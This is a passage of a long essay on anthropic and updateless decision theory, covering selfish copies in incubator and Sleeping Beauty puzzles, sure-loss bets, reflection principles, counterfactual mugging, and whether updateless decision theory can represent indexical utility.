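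After this exchange, Armstrong accepted that the argument for 67p was solid and didn't need gnomes. If the two possible people are called Jack and Roger, Jack can say that he doesn't care about a world in which only Roger exists. But Armstrong also thought that the argument depended partly on the names. If Jack and Roger are exactly alike, Jack may see no real difference between a world with only him in it and a world with only Roger. He will then treat the two heads worlds alike and pay no more than 50p. Armstrong compared this to hearing that your friend is a perfect copy of someone who never existed, which would hardly be a reason to treat him differently.

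Armstrong concluded that both kinds of selfishness are coherent. They are the same when one person has one future, which is the situation in which people learned what "selfish" means, and differ only in stranger cases. A psychologically selfish person would happily use a teleporter that scans her, builds a copy somewhere else and destroys the original, while a physically selfish person might not. Rival theories of personal identity make similar distinctions, but Armstrong thinks the preferences are more fundamental than the theories and sees no point in arguing about which kind is really selfish.

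One reader agreed with most of this but not the last step. The reader argued that there may be a best answer to whether a penguin is a bird, even if people who have seen only sparrows, crows and pigeons disagree about it. This seems fair. Both selfish columns in Armstrong's table are coherent because they assign a value to every world, but one of them might be closer to what people want when they look after themselves.

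Bets that guarantee a loss are unlikely to decide between the competing answers. As *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* points out, an argument from such bets requires someone who loses however the coin lands, and here there may be nobody to lose if it lands one way.

Physical selfishness looks stranger when the incubator is larger. If tails creates *N* people instead of two, a psychologically selfish person still pays at most 50p, but a physically selfish one pays up to £*N*/(*N* + 1). With a trillion people, that is almost the full £1. She resembles Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who is almost certain that the universe is enormous just because such universes contain more observers. Beluga acknowledged this consequence but didn't think it a strong objection. A physically selfish person can also explain her price without claiming to know anything about the coin.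 After heads, the machine creates only one of a trillion possible people, so she almost never exists when the coupon loses.

### When a choice affects whether one exists

A physically selfish person gives a world without her the value 0, but up to this point any other number would have led to the same choice. If that number is *C*, buying the coupon is worth ¼*C* + ½ − ¾*x*, and refusing it is worth ¼*C*. Both include ¼*C*, so it can't affect her choice. As lackofcheese noted, this works only because buying a coupon has no effect on whether she exists.

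Suppose we change the machine so that it predicts whether the people it makes would buy the bet, and creates nobody after heads if they would. Let being alive be worth *L* to Sleeping Beauty, apart from any winnings.

- If she is the sort of person who buys, she exists only after tails. Her prospects are worth ½*C* + ½(*L* + 1 − *x*).
- If she is the sort who refuses, she exists in three cases out of four. Her prospects are worth ¼*C* + ¾*L*.

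Buying is better when *x* is less than 1 − ½(*L* − *C*), so *C* no longer cancels. If she is indifferent between living and never existing, she will pay anything up to £1, because buyers never lose. If being alive is worth £1 more to her than not existing, her limit is 50p. If it is worth £2 more, she won't buy at any price. A psychologically selfish Beauty will pay less, only up to 1 − (*L* − *C*), because she counts the heads world as the loss of a whole life, whichever of the two women would have lived it.

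In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses a case with this structure to object to functional decision theory. An agent who follows that theory asks what would happen if it recommended a given act to everyone who follows it. In Schwarz's case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he might well not exist. He values existing very highly, even in misery, so by this reasoning he should have children. Schwarz objects that the man ends up with a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would have.

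His best choice can depend on *C*, the value he assigns to never existing. Suppose he values a childless life at 10 and a life with children at 2, and there is a 90% chance that he would never have existed if the theory advised against children. A recommendation to have them is then worth 2, and a recommendation against is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9*C*, or 1 + 0.9*C*. If *C* is 0, he should have children. If *C* is 5, he shouldn't, because the recommendation against is worth 5.5. A causal decision theorist in his place doesn't need a value for *C*, because he already exists and nothing he decides now can change that.

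## Why would a copy change its price on learning only its own name?

Selfish people in the incubator can defend a price of either 50p or 67p, depending on what they care about. In the discussion of *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, lackofcheese described someone who would pay 50p at first and 67p a moment later, after learning only which of the two possible people he is. He can predict this change, and a trader who knows about it can take his money without knowing how the coin landed.

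The two possible people are again called Jack and Roger. Whoever exists wakes up without knowing his name and can buy the usual coupon, which pays £1 after tails. Later, somebody tells him his name. The coupon pays the same whether he is Jack or Roger, so you would expect the news not to change its price.

### From 50p to 67p

Suppose he follows this rule. In each possible world, he picks out everyone who might be him, given what he knows, and averages what they receive. If nobody in a world might be him, that world counts as zero. He then weights each world's average by the world's ordinary probability.

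Averaging has some appeal. Armstrong imagines a mind running as a computer program that is about to eat chocolate, stub its toe and then play a game, while the number of computers running identical copies of it rises and falls. If the mind added up its copies' experiences, it should pay to have more computers running during the chocolate and fewer during the stubbed toe. The number doesn't matter if it averages them, which seems sensible because the mind could never detect the difference.

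The table shows what buying the coupon at price *x* is worth to someone who averages.

| World | Probability | Before he hears a name | After he hears "Jack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | −*x* | 0 |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* (average of two) | 1 − *x* (Jack alone) |
| Highest price | | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Before he hears a name, his values match those of a psychologically selfish person, so buying is worth ½ − *x* and he pays up to 50p. Once he knows he is Jack, his values match those of a physically selfish person, so buying is worth ½ − ¾*x* and he pays up to 67p. If he hears "Roger", the two heads rows swap places and he again pays up to 67p.

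### A loss under either name

A trader can exploit the change with two offers. Before he hears his name, she offers him 55p for a coupon that obliges him to pay her £1 on tails. He thinks the coupon is worth 50p, so he accepts. She then tells him his name and offers to sell him the same coupon for 65p, and he accepts again because he now thinks it is worth 67p.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the coupon for 55p | +55p | −45p |
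| Buys it back for 65p | −65p | +35p |
| Result for each person | −10p | −10p |

Everyone who exists loses 10p. The trader makes 10p after heads and 20p after tails, when she has two customers.

One objection to sure-loss arguments of this kind, mentioned in *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009), is that people would foresee the later bets and refuse the first one. But refusing wouldn't help here. If he knows that he will buy at 65p once he hears his name, then by his present standards he expects to lose 15p on that purchase. Selling at 55p first reduces the loss to 10p, so he should still accept the first offer. He would do better to avoid hearing his name, which by his present standards would be worth up to 15p to him.

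### Reflection

Philosophers have discussed a similar requirement for beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called reflection, under which people should treat their future selves as experts. In symbols,

*P*₀(*A*, given that *P*₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*,

where *P*₀ is a person's probability now and *P*₁ is her probability at some later time. If you are certain that you will think rain 70% likely tomorrow morning, you should think it 70% likely now. If you aren't certain what you will think, your probability now should be the average of the ones you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each.

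Under Reflection, people can change their minds as long as their possible new probabilities average to their current one. The halfer Sleeping Beauty whose probability for heads rises to ⅔ if she hears "Monday" would lower it to zero if she heard "Tuesday". She thinks Monday is three times as likely as Tuesday, so the average is ¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × 0 = ½, her current probability. The coupon's price works like a probability for tails, but it rises from ½ to ⅔ under both names, so the average is ⅔ however likely each name is.

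Reflection has many critics. Briggs collects counterexamples, including one about a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, you shouldn't start believing now that you can fly. If you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget it, your later doubts about what you ate are no reason to doubt it now. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would derange him.

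Briggs therefore limits the principle to people who are certain that they will learn only truths and will conditionalise on them, which means adopting the probabilities they already assigned on the supposition that those truths hold. Someone who expects to take the drug can also be led into bets that guarantee a loss, but Briggs regards this as a sign of self-doubt, which is a lesser fault than incoherence. Self-doubt doesn't explain why the man in the incubator changes his price, because he takes no drug, forgets nothing and is told his real name. He accepts the same pricing rule before and after he hears it.

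Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024), in *Too clever by halving*, describe a version of Sleeping Beauty with the same structure. After tails, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. After heads, she wakes on only one of those days, chosen by a second coin. If she learns that it is Monday, she rules out the world in which she wakes only on Tuesday, so they argue that she should then give tails a probability of ⅔. The same goes for Tuesday. They conclude that she should give tails ⅔ even before she learns the day, because she would give it ⅔ whichever day it turned out to be.

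They call this the epistemological sure-thing principle and distinguish it from reflection. In their example, reflection would also require Beauty to wake up with the probability of ½ that she had on Sunday, so the two principles conflict. There is no conflict in the incubator case, because nobody existed before the toss and there is no earlier probability to preserve. Both principles then require only that a copy's price be the same before and after it learns its name.

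### Where the extra 17p comes from

Before he hears his name, averaging amounts to giving a weight of ¼ to each of four cases: Jack after heads, Roger after heads, Jack after tails and Roger after tails. When he hears "Jack", he can rule out the two Roger cases. If he simply removed them, the two Jack cases would remain with equal weights, and his price would stay at 50p.

But he drops the weight on being Roger after heads, because that world no longer contains anyone he might be. He moves the weight on being Roger after tails to Jack, the only person left to average over in that world. Tails therefore gets twice the weight of heads. The same happens if he hears "Roger".

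Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, gives an example that makes this kind of transfer look absurd. Suppose you have no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, will kill you after five seconds unless today is 1 June. You survive. Heads is now possible only if today is 1 June, so you should be about 97% sure of tails (30/31). If you instead moved all the probability from the other 29 heads cases to the case of heads on 1 June, you would still think heads 50% likely.

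The trouble can arise even when the number of people is certain. In Conitzer's (2015) *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. The experimenters toss two fair coins and show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell the coins or the days apart. On Sunday she thinks it 50% likely that the two coins match.

Conitzer applies the "halfer rule", under which she eliminates the worlds that conflict with what she sees and keeps the others in their original proportions. If she sees heads, three equally likely worlds remain (both coins heads, only the first, or only the second). The coins match in only one of them, so her probability for a match falls to ⅓. It also falls to ⅓ if she sees tails. When the experimenters then tell her the day, it returns to ½, whichever day it is. She stays awake and remembers everything between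 seeing the coin and learning the day, so Conitzer calls this perhaps the most egregious violation of reflection he has found.

A selfish person who averages over possible selves would change his prices in the same way. After seeing today's coin, he would pay at most 33p for a coupon that pays £1 if the coins match, and after learning the day he would pay up to 50p. The possible worlds differ only in how many awakenings fit what he has seen. If he saw heads, two awakenings fit if both coins landed heads and one fits if the coins differ, but averaging gives these worlds equal weight. Learning the day then rules out one of the two worlds where the coins differ, while the world where they match keeps all its weight.

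Conitzer considers repairing the halfer view by treating the present awakening as a random pick from all the awakenings in the actual world. If the coins don't match, Beauty then had only a 50% chance of seeing heads, so her probability for a match stays at ½ throughout. In the incubator, a person created after tails had only a 50% chance of being Jack, so the repair keeps the price at 50p. It also lets a halfer deny that the probability of tails rises to ⅔ in Button and colleagues' example. However, the result depends on whom the halfer counts, and lackofcheese pointed out that the order in which he learns things can matter. If Jack hears his name before anything else, he may count only Jacks from the start and arrive at 67p.

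Someone who averages might protest that he updates correctly, because "Jack exists" raises the probability of tails from ½ to ⅔, as does "Roger exists". But both statements are true after tails, and each has a probability of ¾ beforehand, so they can't be mutually exclusive alternatives, one of which he will learn. Gallow explains in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorem protecting people who conditionalise from sure losses assumes that the different things they might learn exclude one another. "I am Jack" and "I am Roger" exclude one another, but they are claims about who he is as well as about the world.

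### Which preferences keep their price

To test the other preferences, we need to know whether Jack's and Roger's decisions are still linked after each hears a different name. Their information then differs only by a label, and Conitzer assumed in his bets against evidential decision theorists that decisions stay linked despite such a difference. If Jack rejects the link, he counts only what his own coupon changes. The table gives the highest price in each case and also includes a man who sums what his possible selves receive instead of averaging it.

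| What he cares about | Before his name | After it, still linked | After it, deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total, but only if he exists | 4/5 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Average, but only if he exists | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| His own money (physically selfish) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Whoever has his mind (psychologically selfish) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
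| Possible selves, added | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Possible selves, averaged | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

As long as the link holds, only the last row changes, as lackofcheese claimed. A physically selfish man doesn't need to know his name, because buying is worth the same to him whether he is Jack or Roger.

If the two decisions are no longer linked, the trader can also exploit the psychologically selfish man. Once Jack decides alone, his choice has no effect on the world in which only Roger exists. He still cares about the loss there, but he no longer thinks he can prevent it, so his price rises to 67p. The two men whose concern depends on their existing lower their prices, because they no longer count the other person's coupon as a result of their own choice.

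The first two rows hold only if Jack calculates consistently. If he cares about the total and counts Roger's coupon after tails, he must also keep counting the world in which only Roger exists. Otherwise his price jumps to 80p, like the one Beluga's gnome recommended. Jack can correct this mistake because he cares about that world whatever his name is, but a man who averages over possible selves stops caring about it when he learns he is Jack.

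### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong first answered that linked decisions remove the problem. If the man treats his decision as setting one price for Jack and Roger together, he can settle on 50p and keep to it after hearing his name. He will then sell at 55p and refuse to buy back at 65p, so the trader can't profit.

lackofcheese agreed that such a commitment would work but thought it would leave the man in an odd position. Suppose he knows he is Jack and somebody offers him a coupon for 55p. By his own present standards, buying is worth ¼ × (−55p) + ½ × 45p, or about 9p, but he has to refuse. Sometimes it makes sense to give up money like this. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, for example, someone pays a small sum after losing a coin toss because people who would pay receive a much larger one when they win. Jack's refusal has no such benefit. If he had turned out to be Roger, he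 would have wanted the coupon for the same reason, so he loses by refusing both as Jack and as Roger.

This seems right, although it means judging the refusal by what the man wants after he hears his name. By his earlier standards, buying at 55p loses 5p. But refusing could only protect Jack's or Roger's money, and each would rather buy once he knows who he is.

Armstrong also suggested that someone who pays 67p would face a similar problem with a coupon whose £1 goes to the other copy. A physically selfish Jack who decides alone would pay nothing for it. But if the decisions are linked, Roger's coupon pays Jack whenever Jack's coupon pays Roger, so Jack would pay up to 67p both before and after he hears his name.

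After lackofcheese spelled out the averaging rule, Armstrong raised a different objection. He doubted that the rule was a valid utility function, because it seemed to mix utility with probability. Jack assigns −*x* to the heads world in which he exists and 0 to the one in which only Roger does, and Roger does the reverse. Each should therefore value a 50-50 mixture of the two worlds at −*x*/2. But a copy who uses the averaging rule and doesn't know his name values it at −*x*.

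If he corrects this, buying is worth ½ × (−*x*/2) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x* before he hears his name, and his price is 67p both before and after he hears it. If he prefers to keep the value of −*x*, he has to assign it to both heads worlds even when he knows he is Jack. He is then psychologically selfish, and his price stays at 50p if the decisions stay linked.

lackofcheese replied that the self-sampling assumption also gives the halfer answer while excluding worlds in which one doesn't exist. Armstrong was happy to conclude that self-sampling might be incoherent as well. That seems too quick. lackofcheese had already observed that a man who follows self-sampling can keep tails at ½ after hearing "Jack", which is what Conitzer's repair achieves. Armstrong's objection still applies to the averaging rule, because it changes the weight of each possible self without treating that weight as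 a probability. lackofcheese admitted that some people might find the result trivial, but thought it worth showing that such a reasonable-sounding preference leads to trouble.

### A film for two

Armstrong suspected that adding over possible selves would fail a similar test if the coupon were replaced with something that benefits both copies, such as an enjoyable film. A man who doesn't know his name would count the enjoyment twice, once for each person he might be, but only once after learning his name.

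To test this, suppose that Jack and Roger both certainly exist. Each can pay £1.50 to show a film in both rooms, and each film gives each man £1 worth of enjoyment. If both pay, each gets £2 of enjoyment for £1.50, a gain of 50p. Before he knows his name, a man who adds the two gains together values this at £1, and afterwards he values it at 50p. He counted the benefit twice at first, as Armstrong expected, but he also counted the cost twice, so he wants the films at both times. lackofcheese defended adding in much the same way, arguing that if Jack hadn't put on a film for Roger, Roger wouldn't have put one on for Jack.

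The same reasoning works for any plan that affects only what Jack and Roger themselves receive. Before a man who adds hears his name, he values the plan at its value to Jack plus its value to Roger. If the plan is worth having whichever name he hears, the sum must be positive. For the coupon, the sum is 2 × (½ − ¾*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2. Averaging removes half of the gain after tails, ½ × (1 − *x*), but none of the loss after heads, so the coupon's value becomes ½ − *x*.

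If only one person gets to choose, a man who adds can still change his mind as Dai's egoist did. A film is worth £2 − £1.50 = 50p to him before he learns that he is the chooser, and £1 − £1.50 = −50p afterwards. But he has then learned who has to pay, which is more than learning a name. lackofcheese noted that the two men stop being indistinguishable as soon as one of them gets the offer.

A different change to the example does produce the problem Armstrong was looking for. Suppose a single film plays if both men press a button, and the £1.50 comes from a charity that both care about as much as their own enjoyment. If a man adds up his possible selves' enjoyment but counts the charity's loss only once, the film is worth £2 − £1.50 = 50p to him before he hears his name and £1 − £1.50 = −50p afterwards, whichever name it is. He can avoid this reversal by also counting the charity's loss once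 for each possible self. The film is then worth £2 − £3 = −£1 beforehand, so he opposes it from the start.

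## Why does updateless decision theory exclude indexical utility?

The man who averages over his possible selves changes his price because hearing his name changes whose money he counts. A trader can't exploit followers of updateless decision theory this way. A follower ranks whole policies by the probabilities she had before she learned anything, picks the best one, and carries it out whatever she learns later. Her ranking stays the same only if her utilities do, and the theory keeps them fixed by assigning utility only to worlds.

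### Ranking policies once

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the theory in a few lines. Every policy *f* has an expected utility,

*EU(f)* = the sum, over all possible world histories *E*, of *M(f, E)* × *U(E)*,

where *M(f, E)* is how likely history *E* would be if the agent followed *f*. The agent finds the policy with the highest total. When it later receives some input *X*, it does whatever that policy prescribes for *X*. The sum doesn't depend on *X*, so the agent could find the best policy once and never calculate again. In simple cases, each world *w* has a fixed prior probability *P(w)* and the policy settles how things go there. The value of a policy is then the sum over worlds of *P(w)* × *U*(*w* under *f*).

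Under this theory, Jane would say nay in the charity game, because her later discovery that tails is 90% likely never enters the sum.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard illustration of the theory is *Counterfactual Mugging*, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted in 2009. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, you would have received $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

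| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who updates on the coin looks only at the tails column and refuses to pay, while someone who follows updateless decision theory looks at the averages and pays, even though she knows she cannot get the $10,000.

The proof that ordinary learning causes no conflict assumes that the act planned for one state affects the payoff only in that state. This assumption fails in Omega's case, because the act planned for tails also determines the payoff after heads. Dai's egoist faced a similar cross-effect between two women, but both of those women exist. In Omega's case, once the coin has landed tails, nobody is living through the heads result.

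*Updateless Decision Theory*, on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work first appeared, explains that the two older theories, causal and evidential decision theory, would both favour paying if asked early enough. Suppose Omega predicts people by scanning them and running a simulation. A causal decision theorist would commit to paying only before the scan, when her commitment would still affect the simulation. An evidential decision theorist would commit even after the scan, as long as she hadn't seen the coin. Both refuse once they know the coin landed tails, unless they suspect that they are the simulation.

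### From Dai's program to functional decision theory

Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory* dates to August 2009, five months after Nesov's puzzle. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives a string of symbols containing all its memories and sensations and returns another string as its decision. The world is a larger program that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places. The algorithm returns the same output wherever it receives the same input, so the decisions of exact copies are linked.

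The algorithm's preferences are about how these larger programs run. It never updates its probabilities on what it observes. If a world doesn't depend on the algorithm's answer to the present input, that world adds the same amount to the value of every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. In the mugging, the heads world does depend on the answer, because Omega's prediction depends on it.

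Without such dependence, the theory gives the same results as ordinary updating. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red and receives a score for accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, as someone who updated after every draw would.

The first version of the theory chose the best answer to each input separately, so an agent's answers to different inputs could be poorly coordinated. Dai corrected this in 2010. In an example on LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent sees heads and expects that it would choose $10 after tails, its best choice is also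 $10. The red and blue buttons pose the same problem. Dai's corrected version compares whole policies, so it always chooses $20.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed a closely related theory and listed Dai's among several similar earlier proposals. A functional decision theorist treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. If a predictor or a twin computes the same function, she assumes that their answer changes with hers. The paper mostly compares single acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares policies. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents the theory to academic philosophers. In the technical report *Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong describes his theory as simply the anthropic version of the updateless and functional theories.

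### Why there is no place for "which one I am"

The function *U* takes a world history and returns a number. Indexical utility, *u(w, i)*, also depends on which individual in that history is the agent. Dai describes the information *U* lacks as a "this is me" pointer, much like the mark in Lewis's centred worlds.

Adding the pointer to the formula doesn't help, because the agent has to rank policies before she has seen anything, including the number on her door, so there is no single *i* to put in. She could give each individual a weight *m(i)* and add up *m(i)* × *u(w, i)*, but the total depends only on *w*, which makes it a world utility. With weights of ½ each, Give ranks above Keep. After the knock, a selfish chooser would want to change the weights to 1 for herself and 0 for the other woman. But then she would be ranking the policies again using what she had learned, which updateless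 decision theory doesn't allow.

In return, the theory protects her from being harmed by what she learns. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a merit of functional decision theory that its followers never expect information to leave them worse off. Selfish copies waiting for the knock do expect it to leave them worse off, but it does no harm if the chooser has to keep to Give.

Selfish agents can use the theory too. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a woman and her psychological twin each receive $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A functional decision theorist who cares only about her own money cooperates, because she reasons that her twin will make the same choice. It doesn't matter which twin she is, since both get more if they cooperate than if they defect.

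It would matter if the policy could treat the twins differently. Suppose they wear numbers and share a utility function that counts only Twin 1's money. The best policy is then for Twin 1 to defect and Twin 2 to cooperate, which gives Twin 1 $1,001,000 and Twin 2 nothing.

### Fixed weights on copies

An updateless agent can care about its copies unequally, as long as the weights never change with what the agent observes. Dai points this out in response to readers who concluded that such agents must care about all their copies equally. The table shows the effect of several sets of weights on the choice between 1 unit for the chooser and 2 for the other copy, assuming that the agent may turn out to be either woman. The numbers in brackets are the values of Keep and Give.

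| What counts | If copy 1 chooses | If copy 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Only copy 1 | Keep (1, 0) | Give (0, 2) |
| Copy 1 by 0.7, copy 2 by 0.3 | Keep (0.7, 0.6) | Give (0.3, 1.4) |
| Both equally | Give (0.5, 1) | Give (0.5, 1) |
| Only the chooser herself (indexical) | Keep (1, 0) | Keep (1, 0) |

If all the weight is on copy 1, both copies care only about copy 1, so copy 2 is not selfish. She would give up 1,000 units of her own to bring copy 1 a single unit.

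No fixed, non-negative weights can reproduce the last row. If the weights are *k*₁ and *k*₂, copy 1 keeps the unit only if *k*₁ is greater than 2*k*₂, and copy 2 keeps it only if *k*₂ is greater than 2*k*₁. Together these require *k*₁ to be greater than 4*k*₁, which is true only if *k*₁ is negative, meaning that the agent wishes copy 1 harm.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

People do seem to be selfish, so in 2011 Dai asked what kind of agent could be selfish. *Where do selfish values come from?* lists three designs for such an agent.

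The first design gives the agent a utility that depends on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. If a machine duplicates such an agent, each duplicate pursues its own stream of perceptions, so the utility is indexical. A commenter suggested that this is enough to explain human selfishness, because we are connected only to our own nervous systems and feel only our own pains. Dai agreed that this explanation fit the first design, but thought the design led to further problems.

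One problem is that the agent refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Another commenter illustrated this with a simplified AIXI that considers only two environments, one for heads and one for tails. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails environment a probability of 1, and paying then just costs it $100. Other commenters weren't sure that this applies to the full model. AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could run, but no computer could run AIXI exactly, so it can't recognise itself or its copies in any of those worlds. Dai offered his case of the copied egoist, which avoids this complication, as an objection that might be easier to accept.

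The second design is a world utility that contains a fixed description of the agent. Humans aren't born with such a description. This design fits updateless decision theory, and an agent built this way has no reason to rewrite itself. But if the agent is duplicated and the description fits only one copy, both copies will work for that copy's benefit, as in the first row of the table.

In the third design, the agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Before the knock, both copies have observed the same things, so they care about each other equally and prefer Give. When the chooser hears the knock and the woman next door doesn't, the chooser stops caring about her and prefers Keep. The mugging works the same way, because nobody in the heads world has seen the coin land tails.

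The first and third designs are therefore not reflectively consistent. Before the toss or the knock, either agent would want to rewrite itself so that its later self would pay Omega or choose Give. Dai thought that humans might be agents of the first or third kind, or might once have been and since changed themselves into the second kind. He was unsure whether a person who noticed the conflict should freeze her present values, return to earlier ones, or do nothing.

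Twelve years later, Dai still had no answer. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists indexical values first among its open problems. He wrote that updateless decision theory (UDT) "solves" this problem only by implicitly assuming that the agent has no such values. The assumption is built into the kind of utility function UDT uses, and it doesn't seem to hold for humans. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any problem on the list and doubted whether UDT was on the right track. He has since said that he no longer fully endorses UDT, though he thinks it is better than any other specific approach he knows.

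### A bomb in the left-hand box

Dai's point also affects a well-known objection to functional decision theory in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You have to take one of two transparent boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100 and Left is free, but you can see a live bomb in Left that will burn you to death if you take that box. As *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the case, a predictor put the bomb there if it predicted that you would take Right on seeing a bomb, and otherwise put nothing there. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't set an example for anyone.

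Functional decision theory recommends Left. A policy of taking Right almost always costs you $100. If your policy is to take Left, you almost always find it empty, and your expected loss is *D* divided by a trillion trillion, where *D* is the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill and many others find it absurd to take a box that you can see will kill you.

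Dai thinks the case is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of you sees. Suppose the simulation sees an empty box. Your policy can then be to take Left if Left is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. The simulation takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves the box empty. If you see a bomb, the predictor has made a rare mistake, and you should take Right and pay the $100, as updateless decision theory also recommends.

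Now suppose the simulation sees a bomb. Then if you see one, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you are the simulation, you will cease to exist as soon as you choose. The table shows what a selfish person could lose.

| | If she is the simulation | If she is the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | 0 | *D* |
| Takes Right | 0 | $100 |

She should take Right, since she may be the real person and loses nothing by it if she isn't. Dai observes that updateless decision theory can't produce this answer, because its utility function gives a world the same utility whether she is the simulation or the real person in it. A simulation that followed the theory would take Left to save the real person $100.

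If she cared about the real person whether or not she was that person, she could take Left without being updateless. Suppose she expects to take Left. The simulation will then certainly see a bomb, but the real person almost never will, so if she sees one, she can be nearly sure that she is the simulation. Taking Left causes the predictor to leave the real person's box empty, so a causal decision theorist who cared about the real person in this way would have no reason to change her mind. Much of the disagreement in this version of the case comes from what she cares about.

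A commenter objected that even a selfish person would commit herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but replied that without a binding commitment, it would be rational for her to take Right. He didn't know how to argue against that choice without showing that selfish values of this kind are mistaken.

Other critics deny that they might be simulations. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious person knows she isn't the simulation. The essay adds that a self-interested simulation wouldn't care what happened to its real-world version, which is close to Dai's own point. One reader replied that if people can tell themselves apart from their simulations, the simulations won't predict them well. The same reader thought that functional decision theory does become rather incoherent for someone with indexical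 selfishness, but that every other decision rule does too. That goes too far, since a causal decision theorist can calculate what a selfish chooser should do, even though she can't get her earlier self to agree.

### Is caring only about the real world indexical too?

*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* also describes a predictor that simulates people while they sleep and wakes only those who, according to the simulation, will cut off their own leg thirty years later. The essay argues that a person who is already awake has nothing to gain by cutting off her leg, so doing it would be mad. Her objection is that the sacrifice would help her only in a possible situation that isn't the real one, not that it would help some other copy.

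A person can object to updateless decision theory on these grounds without being selfish. Suppose all the money in the counterfactual mugging belongs to a charity. If the coin lands tails, paying costs the charity $100 and gains it nothing. Someone who wants the charity to have as much money as possible in the real world will refuse, even though her utility depends only on the world.

One critic who took this position in a discussion with Dai cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to stick to a plan made before knowing which world was real. Dai found this puzzling, because the later self knows more about which world is real, so the earlier self should have no reason to overrule it. He thought the conflict would make more sense if many possible worlds existed and a person came to care only about those she found herself in. Her values would then really change, though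 he found this a strange way to be altruistic.

The critic answered that only the incentives change. In an example from Derek Parfit, a driver will rescue you from the desert only if she predicts that you will pay her once you reach the city. In the desert, you want to be someone who will pay. In the city, paying gains you nothing, although you value money and survival as you did before.

This answer seems right, but the same behaviour can also be described as a change of values. Instead of updating on tails, the agent could keep her prior probabilities and give every heads outcome zero value. She would make the same choices, but her utility would now depend on which world she was in. David Lewis held that the word "actual" works this way, referring to whichever world the speaker is in. On this description, caring only about the actual world is indexical, although it depends on which world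 the agent is in rather than which person she is.

The two kinds of mark still differ morally. If there is only one real world, nobody loses anything when the agent ignores the heads result. But if Dai's chooser refuses to choose Give, the choice ignores a woman who exists and would have received 2 units. Someone can therefore refuse Omega and still choose Give. Updateless decision theory rules out both refusals with a single formula, but an argument against one isn't necessarily an argument against the other.

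A symmetrical version of the mugging offers a possible argument for caring about unreal outcomes, but it doesn't show that you need to. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid after the opposite result. People who always pay gain $9,900 however the coin lands, and people who always refuse get nothing. If your answers to heads and tails are linked, you can pay purely for the $9,900 you will receive in the real world.

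### Attempts to translate indexical wishes

Some indexical utilities can become world utilities without loss. Suppose *u(w, i)* = *a(i)* × *U(w)* + *c(i)*, where *a(i)* is positive and neither *a(i)* nor *c(i)* depends on the world. If every individual exists in every world, they all rank policies by the expected value of *U*. The god with a fixed bonus for living on the tallest mountain is an example.

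A similar distinction applies to preferences about time. LessWrong motivates updateless decision theory with people who like $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, but strongly prefer the $200 if both dates are a year later. Their ranking changes as "now" moves. If each week of waiting instead reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, moving "now" multiplies all values by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

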